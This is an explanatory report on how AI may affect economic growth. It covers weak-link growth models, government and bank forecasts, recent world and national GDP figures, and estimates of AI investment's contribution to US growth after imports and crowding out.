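*Y = [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

*Y₁* and *Y₂* are the amounts of each task done, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. If *σ* is below 1, the tasks are poor substitutes. At *σ* = ½ the formula reduces to *Y* = 1/(1/*Y₁* + 1/*Y₂*).

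Suppose that 100 people write software and another 100 install it in hospitals, and that each person does one unit of work. Output is then 1/(1/100 + 1/100) = 50. If AI makes the programmers a thousand times as productive, they produce 100,000 units, and output rises to 1/(1/100,000 + 1/100) = 99.9. A thousandfold improvement in half the economy almost doubles total output, and most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, which raises output to 91.

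Output rises further if people can change jobs. The best arrangement, with about six programmers and the other 194 people installing software, brings output to 188, or 3.8 times its original level. The table compares this with the result if the tasks were easier to substitute.

| How easily one task replaces the other | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if people move to where they add most |
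|---|---|---|
| Poorly (*σ* = ½) | 2 times | 3.8 times |
| Moderately (*σ* = 1) | 32 times | 32 times |
| Perfectly | 500 times | 1,000 times |

The first row also shows why Hulten's theorem fails for large changes. Programming's share of the workforce falls from half to 3%, so further improvements in it hardly matter. Someone who kept multiplying by the original share of one half would predict a 32-fold gain. An activity that makes up 2% of the economy, roughly software's share, would add only about 2% to output if it became unlimited and nobody changed jobs.

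Jones and Tonetti use a much larger version of this model to study past automation. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, and that most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, 87% of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would not have happened, even if the machines of 1950 had improved as fast as they did.

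They then simulate the future with automation in both production and research. If AI continues the pattern of the past seventy years, growth keeps rising but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links.

The first of these paths technically meets the definition of the accelerationist curve, since the growth rate never stops rising, but it rises by only about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nobody could detect that in GDP figures for decades, and it wouldn't matter to most people who argue about AI and growth.

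These numbers are tentative. Jones and Tonetti label the draft preliminary, and they measured which tasks firms had automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects to the range of scenarios. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest one, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than the model allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links.

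Fast automation could produce fast growth even in an economy with weak links. Suppose there are many equally important tasks with *σ* = ½, the automated ones cost nothing, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks. Output can then reach at most 1/(1 − automated share)² times its original level. With half the tasks automated, the maximum is 4 times the original output, as in the example above. At 90% it is 100 times, and at 99% it is 10,000 times. An economy that went from half to 90% in twenty years could grow by as much as 17% a year with its weak links still in place. Real growth would be slower because chips and electricity cost money, but weak links hold growth down only as long as people still do a sizable share of the tasks.

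The models disagree less than the forecasts do. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough, and Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, the journal version of his essay, calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. The main question is how long it will take to automate the last human tasks, in research as well as in production. A clinical trial takes years however quickly AI designs the drug, and robots still struggle with housework that any teenager can do. None of the models predicts when that will change. They base the pace of automation on either the past or trends in AI, which lead to very different estimates.

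### The forecasts of governments and banks

Official forecasters mostly leave out the research loop. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget forecaster, built AI into its ten-year forecast for the US economy. The adjustment adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036 (AEI, *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, 2026). Output would be 1% higher in 2036 than without AI (Bove, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, 2026).

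CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to raise productivity growth, but not by enough to make total growth accelerate, as an ageing population and lower immigration limit the supply of labour. It projects that GDP will grow by 1.8% a year through 2036, while the Trump administration expects 3.0%. CBO completed its economic forecast in December 2025, so it couldn't take account of the past year's progress in AI, and it names AI's contribution to growth as one of its main uncertainties.

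The OECD's range of 0.2 to 0.6 points a year depends on AI being used considerably more widely and intensively than it is now. Xinhua reports that fewer than 10% of individuals use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it haven't yet reorganised their work around it. The OECD presents AI as a reason growth might exceed its current projections.

Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, starting once adoption is widespread. The bank assumed that AI could affect a much larger share of tasks than Acemoglu did, and that most displaced workers would find other productive jobs. AI Frontiers attributes the gap between the Goldman and OECD forecasts to different assumptions about obstacles to adoption. In its account, the OECD expects licensing rules, legal liability and the habits of large organisations to slow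 adoption, while Goldman expects companies to invest wherever the returns are good and overcome those obstacles.

Goldman and the OECD may agree on the size of the eventual gain and differ only on how long it will take. If AI eventually makes the economy 15% more productive, and the gain is spread over ten years, it adds 1.4 percentage points a year to growth, close to Goldman's forecast. Over twenty years, which AI Frontiers estimates is how long computers took to become established, it adds 0.7 points a year. Over the forty years that electricity took, it adds 0.35 points, in the middle of the OECD's range.

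| Forecast | Effect of AI | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.1 points a year | AI changes about 5% of the economy's tasks and doesn't affect research |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 points a year to 2036 | generative AI spreads while the workforce grows slowly |
| OECD | 0.2 to 0.6 points a year | people use AI more widely and intensively than today |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year | Acemoglu's method with larger inputs |
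| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | widespread adoption, and displaced workers find new jobs |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | total growth of 2.5% by 2075 | weak links persist and automation continues as in the past |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | infinite income around 2060 | every industry automates like the computer industry |
| Korinek and Suh | total growth of up to 18% a year | AI learns to do every human task |
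| Davidson and colleagues | singularity within six years | AI fully automates software research and 5% of other research |

The first five rows show a boost to productivity from using AI, and the last four show economies in which automation keeps changing the growth rate. Averaging them would make little sense, because a forecaster who gives an 80% chance to Goldman's figure and 20% to growth of 18% a year doesn't expect growth to be near the average of the two.

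### Observations that would separate the models

GDP growth is a poor test of these forecasts in the short run. AI would raise output over ten years by less than 1% with Acemoglu's inputs and by 16% with Goldman's, a gap that statisticians could probably detect. They couldn't tell whether AI was adding 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, because ordinary revisions to the data are larger than that difference. The mechanisms in the growth models should be visible in data before their effect on GDP is.

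AI Frontiers suggests watching wages. If AI can do only work that is easy to check, copywriters' pay should fall while the pay of nurses, teachers and electricians holds steady. If AI is moving steadily into harder work, wage gaps should narrow across many occupations, faster than retraining could explain. In May 2026 it reported no such narrowing, and adoption was below 10% in most sectors. But a fall in pay only for easily checked work would fit both the weak-links model and Acemoglu's forecast, since both imply that demand shifts towards the work AI can't do.

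Spending gives a more direct test of weak links. If tasks are poor substitutes, an automated task's share of income should shrink as the task gets cheaper, as programming's did in the example. If AI services become much cheaper and customers buy so much more that their share of GDP keeps climbing, either the tasks are better substitutes than Jones and Tonetti assume or AI is taking over new tasks quickly. The economy's overall capital share is harder to interpret because automating more tasks raises it and improving the machines lowers it, so it could stay flat for years while both were happening.

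Discoveries that grow with computing power instead of the number of scientists would be strong evidence that the research loop is working. AI Frontiers proposes tracking patents per dollar of research spending, the time from the start of a project to its first patent, and success rates in clinical trials. In May it found no clear upturn in scientific productivity, but these measures lag by years. Mathematics and software should speed up first because computers can check the answers, but that alone wouldn't show that the loop works for medicines or batteries.

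Davidson and colleagues' model suggests two further things to measure. One is how long each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes when the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay about the same. If each doubling takes less time than the last, software research may be able to sustain its own acceleration. The other is how much research AI has automated outside software, because even 5% matters in their simulation. Their economic loop also requires companies to earn enough from AI to keep paying for more of it. Wachter and Wachter (2026) look for evidence in that investment in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*.

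## World and national growth figures since 2019

World growth isn't rising. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the world economy grew by 3.3% in 2023, 3.4% in 2024 and 3.4% in 2025, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the IMF has since raised its 2025 figure to 3.5%, but expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. All these rates are below the 2000 to 2019 average of 3.7% a year, an IMF figure that ISO 500's *Global economic weakness persisted in 2024* quotes.

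The OECD's December growth projections are almost flat too, at 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028. In September, the OECD had projected 2.9% for 2026, Xinhua reports. That upward revision of 0.3 percentage points is three times the rise projected between 2026 and 2028.

| Growth of real GDP, % | World | United States | Euro area | South Korea | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
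| 2008–17 average | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| 2019 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −6.0 | −0.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 2021 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| 2022 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| 2024 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 2025 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| 2026 forecast | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

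The figures up to 2025 come from the IMF's April tables. The forecasts are the OECD's from December, except those for Taiwan (IMF, April) and China (IMF, October).

The World Bank publishes lower numbers. In June it forecast growth of 2.5% for 2026, the weakest outside a recession in nearly twenty years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’*. Much of the gap comes from how the two institutions combine national figures. The IMF adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as China and India. The World Bank converts output at market exchange rates, and on that basis the IMF's April forecast for 2026 is 2.6% instead of 3.1%.

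World economic growth averaged about 3.4% a year in the 2000s and between 3.0% and 3.2% in the 2010s, depending on the edition of the World Bank's data. The bank expects growth of 2.8% in 2027, which is 0.4 percentage points below the 2010s average, according to The Star's *World Bank lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 2.5 pct* (2026).

Because of the pandemic, the growth trend since 2019 depends heavily on the starting year. Growth appears to surge if a chart begins in 2020 and to collapse if it begins in 2021. According to the World Bank (2026), the 2020s are on track to be the weakest decade for growth since the 1960s, but its *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) also describes the five years after the 2020 recession as the strongest recovery of its kind in more than six decades. Both statements are true because the recovery started from a very deep slump. From 2019 to 2025, world output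 grew by about 2.9% a year in the IMF's figures.

Small changes from year to year are even less informative, because revisions can reverse them. In October 2025, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) estimated that world growth had slowed from 3.5% in 2023 to 3.3% in 2024. Six months later, the IMF's revised estimates showed growth rising from 3.3% to 3.4% over the same two years.

### Selling AI hardware and using AI

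Taiwan and South Korea are the clearest exceptions to the flat world figures. Taiwan's economy grew by 8.7% in 2025, three times its average rate for 2008–17. The OECD expects South Korea's to grow by 3.8% in 2026 because of global demand for semiconductors, according to *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. In April the IMF had expected half that rate.

This growth doesn't depend on the chips making anyone more productive. When a Korean factory sells memory chips to an American data centre, Korean exports and GDP rise in the same quarter. The data centre's customers produce more only if they find a good use for the AI, which could take years. Taiwan's rapid growth is therefore strong evidence that companies are buying AI hardware, but hardly any evidence that AI is improving its users' work.

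As with data-centre spending, the boost to growth lasts only while sales keep rising, and the OECD expects South Korean growth to fall back as chip exports slow. In April, the IMF forecast a more extreme slowdown in Taiwan, where the economy would grow by 5.2% in 2026 but end the year 0.8% smaller than it started. Both figures can be right because annual growth compares a year's average output with the previous year's. Taiwan's output rose by 12.4% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, so it began 2026 far above its 2025 average and would record strong annual growth even if it then stopped growing. Chip demand has since been stronger than the IMF expected, at least in South Korea, so Taiwan may have avoided the decline.

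Taiwan and South Korea together produce less than 3% of world output, so even if both grew four percentage points faster than usual, world growth would rise by only about a tenth of a point.

If using AI were already raising growth a lot, the effect should show up in rich economies that use AI but make little of the hardware. The euro area grew by 1.4% in 2025, and the OECD expects only about 1% in 2026. The IMF's October forecasts are 0.7% for Japan, down from 1.2%, and 1.3% for the United Kingdom, the same as in 2025 (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*). This is only weak evidence against a large effect so far, because all three economies import energy, and the war in the Middle East has made it expensive.

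China and the United States both make AI systems, and together they account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to Fortune. Chinese growth has still slowed, and Lichtenberg points to a long property slump and weak consumer demand. American growth of 2.5% in 2026 would be faster than the 2.1% of 2025 but slower than in 2023 or 2024, when companies were investing far less in AI.

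*AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) distinguishes countries that only use imported digital tools from countries such as China, India and South Korea, which can also produce and export digital goods. The second group attracts steadier foreign investment. But Estevao warns that if AI remains confined to a few large technology companies and their suppliers, the economy will be vulnerable once investment peaks. Producers would be hurt first, because their customers can postpone buying a new server much more easily than they can stop using AI that has become part of their daily work.

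### Reading the American quarters

The quarterly figures for the United States look more like an acceleration, but the economy had grown almost as fast fifteen months earlier. Annualised growth rose from 0.2% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third. If growth kept rising at that pace, it would pass 8% by the middle of 2027. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts a longer run of the same data, in which growth rose from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4.0% in the second, then fell to 0.2% by the fourth.

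Swings of this size are normal because annualising magnifies small shifts in timing. If late deliveries push 0.25% of one quarter's output into the next, annualised growth is about one percentage point lower in that quarter and two points higher in the next, even though the economy's underlying pace has not changed. A shutdown also closed much of the federal government for the first six weeks of the fourth quarter of 2025, which reduced growth in that quarter and raised it in the next, after staff had returned to work.

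It would take roughly four years of data to tell a growth trend of 3% from one of 2%. The five American growth rates above have a standard deviation of two percentage points, so a typical quarter is about two points from the average. If each quarter's error is independent, averaging *n* quarters reduces the typical error to 2/√*n*. Distinguishing the two trends with the usual 95% confidence requires an error of about half a point, which takes 16 quarters. An acceleration to 10% would be obvious within about a year.

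Revisions add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates American GDP, first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%. In November, its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised this to 4.3%, mainly because of higher estimates of investment and consumer spending. About two-thirds of the change came from faster growth in spending before adjusting for inflation, which the agency raised from 5.6% to 6.2%, and the rest came from a lower estimate of inflation. Brown attributes part of the revision to companies' investment in AI infrastructure and software.

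President Trump called for an investigation and alleged that the revision was deliberate, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). But revisions are routine because the agency publishes its first estimate before it has complete data. It will publish a third estimate on 23 December.

The quarter was probably strong. Gross domestic income, which the BEA also calculates, grew by 4.4%. It adds up wages, profits and other incomes, and should in principle equal GDP. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew faster, by 5.8%, though that figure includes purchases of imported chips, which add nothing to American output.

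The fourth quarter may not be as strong. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) shows an Atlanta Fed "nowcast" of 2.9%, an estimate of current growth based on the monthly data available so far. Brown reports that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October. If the nowcast is right, growth will have slowed by about as much as it was rising according to the accelerationist line.

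### The other forces on growth

The war has reduced world growth in 2026 by raising the price of energy. The IMF's October forecast assumed an average oil price of $96 a barrel for the year, nearly 41% more than in 2025. In April the IMF estimated that without the war it would have forecast growth of 3.4% for 2026 instead of 3.1%, according to China Daily's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026).

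The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* for April assumed that the disruption would fade by the middle of the year. It didn't, and by October the IMF assumed that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz would resume by the following March. Yet it again forecast growth of 3.1%, so something else must have been stronger than it expected.

The OECD says AI investment has helped keep world growth steady, but it also credits government support, alternative supplies of energy and the ability of firms to adapt. Companies and governments have run down their energy stocks, and many households have spent their savings. Part of the steadiness therefore comes from reserves that can be used only once and that would have supported growth in 2026 with or without AI.

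In December 2025 the OECD (2025) expected higher tariffs to slow the American economy as they took full effect, and it forecast growth of 1.7% for 2026. Its forecast is now 0.8 percentage points higher. Either the tariffs slowed growth less than the OECD expected or something else offset their effect.

Ageing affects growth more slowly, by reducing the share of people who work. Along with weak investment and productivity, it has lowered estimates of potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain without overheating. The World Bank puts the world's potential growth at 3.6% a year for the 2000s, 2.8% for the 2010s and about 2.2% for the current decade, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*. Two of the bank's economists, Kenworthy and Papagianni, take the midpoint of early studies and suggest that AI could add 0.6 percentage points in the 2030s.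 If potential growth would otherwise stay at 2.2%, a gain of that size would only return it to the 2.8% of the 2010s.

Growth in rich countries has picked up more per person than in total. In the IMF's April tables, total output in advanced economies grew by 1.7% in 2023, 1.8% in 2024 and 1.9% in 2025, while output per person grew by 0.9%, 1.2% and 1.6%. The gap narrowed because population growth fell from about 0.8% a year to 0.3%. Most of that fall was probably due to lower immigration, since births and deaths don't change that fast. The rise in growth per person is the nearest thing to an acceleration in the annual figures. But growth per person was 1.9% in 2018 and 1.5% in 2019, and the IMF expects 1.6% in 2026 and 1.5% in 2027. The rise looks like a recovery from two poor years, and AI would not explain the faster growth in 2018.

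### Growth without AI

Because many other forces affect growth, a steady world rate could hide a gain from AI. Suppose world output would have grown by 2.8% in 2026 without AI or the war, but AI added 0.6 points and the war subtracted 0.3. Growth would be 3.1%. It would also be 3.1% if growth without AI or the war were 3.3% and AI added only 0.1 points. The GDP figures are the same in both cases, so anyone who says AI is offsetting the other forces needs an estimate of growth without AI, which economists call a counterfactual.

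In 2024, before most of the AI investment took place, the IMF predicted that world growth would fall to 2.8% by the end of the decade without new policies or a boost from emerging technologies. Growth of 3.1% or 3.2% in a year of war is somewhat better than that, but the prediction was for around 2030, and the IMF's forecast errors are larger than this difference. In April 2025 it expected growth of 2.8% that year, according to ISO 500, and growth was 3.5%. AI spending contributed to the higher-than-expected growth, but the World Bank also credits companies that stockpiled goods, investors' appetite for risk and supply chains that adapted to the tariffs.

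Another approach is to remove AI investment from the national accounts and see what is left. Estevao does this informally for the United States and concludes that GDP would have been "markedly weaker" without AI. This conclusion assumes that the builders, electricity and money now going into data centres would otherwise have gone unused.

Differences between countries are a little more informative, because the same war and world economy affect them all. Over the past year, the OECD has raised its 2026 growth forecast for the United States by 0.8 percentage points and lowered its forecast for the euro area from 1.2% to about 1%. The IMF's forecast for South Korea rose from 1.9% in April to 3.3% in October. Growth has beaten expectations in South Korea, which sells AI equipment, and in the United States, which has the largest AI companies. This fits the claim that AI spending is raising demand.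 But energy explains part of the gap between America and Europe, since the United States exports it and the euro area imports it.

Evidence that using AI raises growth would ideally come from a country that adopted AI widely, made little of the hardware and gained no advantage from the war, but still grew faster than similar countries that adopted AI more slowly.

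## How much of recent growth is AI spending

In September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of that year. Growth from everything else came to 0.1% a year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, later said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025 (Gizmodo, *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year*). The estimates differ mainly because Hatzius subtracted imports and Furman did not.

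Furman's percentage was so high partly because growth was low. The economy grew at an average annualised rate of 1.6% in those two quarters, so the two categories contributed about 1.5 percentage points. The BEA has since raised its estimate of growth for the half-year to about 2%, so the same 1.5 points would now be about 70% of growth. Contributions in percentage points are easier to compare than shares, because a share changes when the estimate of total growth is revised, even if investment is unchanged.

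### One server rack in the national accounts

Statisticians add up spending with this identity:

*GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports*

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other terms already include them. If an American household buys a $500 phone from Korea, consumption and imports each rise by $500, and American GDP doesn't change. The subtraction only removes the foreign output counted in consumption. The purchase doesn't reduce American output, though commentators often call imports a drag on growth.

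The same happens with AI hardware, on a larger scale. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates the cost of installing an Nvidia server rack, a cabinet with 72 AI chips. The rack itself costs about $3 million, and its share of the land, building, power supply, cooling and other costs adds another $1.5 million. The table assumes that 90% of the rack and 10% of the construction work come from abroad.

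| $ million | Cost | Investment | Imports | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| Building, power, cooling and other | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| Land | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.51 | 4.39 | 2.84 | 1.55 |

Land adds nothing to GDP because nobody produced it. The company reports $4.5 million of capital spending, but GDP rises by about a third of that, mostly from the work of builders and electricians. A third may be too high, because some power and cooling equipment is also imported. It may also be too low, because part of the rack's price pays for Nvidia's design work in the United States, which the trade figures may not fully record.

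Timing can also distort estimates of AI's contribution to growth. Suppose an imported server rack arrives in September and sits in a warehouse until November. In the third quarter it counts as an import and an addition to inventories. In the fourth it leaves inventories and becomes fixed investment. GDP is correct in both quarters, but an economist who compares only fixed investment with imports will wrongly find that AI reduced growth in the third quarter and raised it in the fourth.

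### What is left after subtracting imports

Carpinelli and her colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted imports from technology investment for the first three quarters of 2025. This reduced its contribution to annualised growth in the first quarter from more than a percentage point to almost 0.3 points. The adjusted contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put this at around 20% of growth over the nine months, though their rounded figures give closer to 15%. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters, but those figures include spending on imports, so the comparison slightly understates AI's relative contribution.

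Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) use a broader list of AI spending in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They add up software, data-centre buildings, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts, scaled down to exclude an estimate of what households bought. According to their results, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, AI spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after. The BEA now puts total growth in that quarter at 0.2%, so the contribution was nearly four times total growth before subtracting imports and most of it after. For the first quarter of 2026, their estimate after subtracting imports was 0.73 points.

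These estimates depend on which imports the economist counts. The bank TD Securities, in a note reposted in TMGM's *US GDP*, concludes that AI lowered growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 by close to 0.6 points. Unlike the Fed economists, it subtracts imports of semiconductors as well as computers. But buying an imported chip can't lower GDP, for the reason above. A large negative figure more likely means that companies were storing chips, or that some chips went into products outside the AI category.

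Menzie Chinn of the blog Econbrowser also subtracts both kinds of import. In *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), he finds that AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled out in every recent quarter except the second of 2026. They did so again in the third quarter, when the economy grew by 4.3%, according to his *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The BEA's November revision had raised both figures.

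Investment grew quickly in that quarter. First estimates put annualised growth in spending at 37.4% for computers and 9.6% for software (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). Consumer spending grew by 3.8%, which accounts for about 2.5 points of growth. Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) attributes most of the improvement on the second quarter to companies adding to their inventories. But Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, the part of AI spending that is mostly American, so "about zero" is probably too low.

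In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, uses several definitions of AI spending to estimate its share of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Spending on all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction accounted for 50% of that growth. Excluding items such as photocopiers and medical instruments reduces the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips reduces it to 36%.

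Imports make much less difference in Knightley's calculation than in Chinn's, partly because Knightley compares whole years, which smooths out the timing of deliveries. He also assumes import prices have risen steeply, so much of the increase in the import bill reflects higher chip prices rather than more chips. If he had assumed smaller price rises, real imports would have grown faster and AI's net contribution would have been smaller.

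Other forecasters publish a single number. Oxford Economics estimates in its *US AI Tracker* (2026) that AI spending added 0.4 points to growth in 2025 "through various channels", and expects a similar contribution in 2026. Pantheon Macroeconomics puts the direct boost at around 0.2 points. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimates 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His figure is close to other economists' estimates that don't subtract imports.

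Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's contribution to growth has changed only slightly from "basically zero". 方's *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Goldman estimated that about $600 billion a year of AI spending was adding 0.1 percentage points to growth. 中金在线's *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点* (2026) gives the same figure for a Goldman study from August. But 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026) translates the passage as saying that indirect effects reduce AI's contribution by 0.1 percentage points. All three report that Goldman considers the contribution small.

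| Estimate | Period | Points of annual growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's first calculation | first half of 2025 | about 1.5 | no |
| Slok | recent growth, November 2026 | 1.3 | probably not |
| Soto and colleagues | first quarter of 2026 | 0.7 | yes, computers |
| Oxford Economics | 2025 | 0.4 | unclear |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | first three quarters of 2025 | 0.2 to 0.6 | yes, computers |
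| Pantheon Macroeconomics | 2026 | 0.2 | yes |
| Soto and colleagues | fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.1 | yes, computers |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 0.1 | yes |
| Chinn | third quarter of 2026 | about 0 | yes, computers and chips |

### AI investment as a share of GDP

Imports matter less when measuring only the size of the spending. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% of American GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) explains that the first figure is the average for 2015–2022, before the boom. So AI accounts for roughly half of the 1.4%.

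Because Epoch AI can't observe AI spending directly, it extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment to the present and attributes any spending above that trend to AI. It then adds data-centre construction, from a government survey, and its own estimate for networking equipment. This method would overstate AI's share if spending on ordinary office computing had also accelerated, and understate it if companies were postponing laptop purchases to pay for AI.

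A rise of 0.7% of GDP over three years is a little under a quarter of a point a year. If three-quarters of the equipment comes from abroad, less than a tenth of a point a year is left for American output. This rough estimate is close to Goldman's and uses no quarterly trade data.

Spending has grown quickly since then. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. That already exceeds the telecoms boom of the late 1990s as a share of the economy. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) projects that the boom could require 3.6% of GDP every year through 2032.

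### Growth without the boom

None of these figures measures how much the economy would have grown without AI, because other projects would have used some of the same workers and money. Furman made this point about his own 92% figure. He reasoned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and extra growth in other sectors might have made up for about half of AI's contribution. The economy would then have grown by a little under 1% a year, which is weak but well above 0.1%.

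In November 2026 Furman used FRB/US, a model of 284 equations that the Fed's staff use for forecasting, to simulate the economy with and without the extra data-centre spending since the middle of 2024. He assumed that 75% of that spending went on imports. GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was only about 0.3% higher with the extra spending, which is just over a tenth of a percentage point a year over a little more than two years. Furman's earlier figure started much of the excitement, but his new estimate is almost the same as Goldman Sachs's.

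In the model, the Fed raises interest rates in response to the extra demand, because unemployment was already low and inflation above target when the boom began. Higher rates discourage house building and other projects that depend on borrowing, an effect economists call crowding out. Furman stresses that a different model could give a different answer. His simulation also leaves out any gains in productivity.

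Some direct evidence suggests that AI spending is crowding out other investment. House building fell at a 3.3% annualised rate in the third quarter of 2026, its sixth fall in seven quarters, according to Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026). Baker also describes widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, though he attributes part of the shortage to deportations. Furman finds that spending on commercial and industrial buildings other than data centres and power fell by 13% over the past year, after adjusting for costs, with factories down by 22%. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) attributes all growth in public companies' capital spending since the start of 2024 to firms that spoke positively about AI. Investment by the other firms shrank slightly.

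Goldman's economists think people exaggerate the problem. Data centres make up only 9% of private non-residential construction, and their growth coincided with the end of a wave of subsidised factory building, which freed workers and materials. The end of that wave also explains much of the fall in factory construction better than AI does. AI companies now issue nearly a quarter of investment-grade bonds, but other firms still pay unusually little above government rates to borrow, 财联社 reports. The ten-year government rate, however, is about one percentage point higher than a year ago. Most commentators blame AI spending for most of the rise. Baker isn't sure, and thinks investors may expect the Fed to keep its rate higher.

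Even modest crowding out could cancel the direct boost. In Furman's figures, private investment outside computing and communications fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. That fall of 0.7% of GDP is about twice the American-made part of the extra AI spending, roughly 0.3%. If AI caused half the decline, and American firms would have done most of the lost work, the two effects would roughly offset each other. Nobody knows how much of the decline AI caused, and expensive energy probably also explains some of the weakness in housing.

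### Spending out of share gains

AI has also raised growth through the stock market, perhaps by more than through data centres. When Furman adds the rise in AI-related share prices to his simulation, the total gain in GDP doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. Shareholders spend part of their gains on restaurants, cars and holidays, and American businesses supply a much larger share of these than of servers.

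Knightley roughly estimates that this wealth effect has added $144 billion a year to spending, or 0.44% of GDP. Households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since the release of ChatGPT, and he assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which gives about $500 billion over three and a half years. He chose a low rate because most of the gains went to the richest fifth of households, who spend less than a cent of each extra dollar, while poorer households spend more than seven cents. He counts the entire rise in household wealth as an effect of AI, but shares would surely have risen somewhat without it. Furman attributes about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies to seven AI-related stocks.

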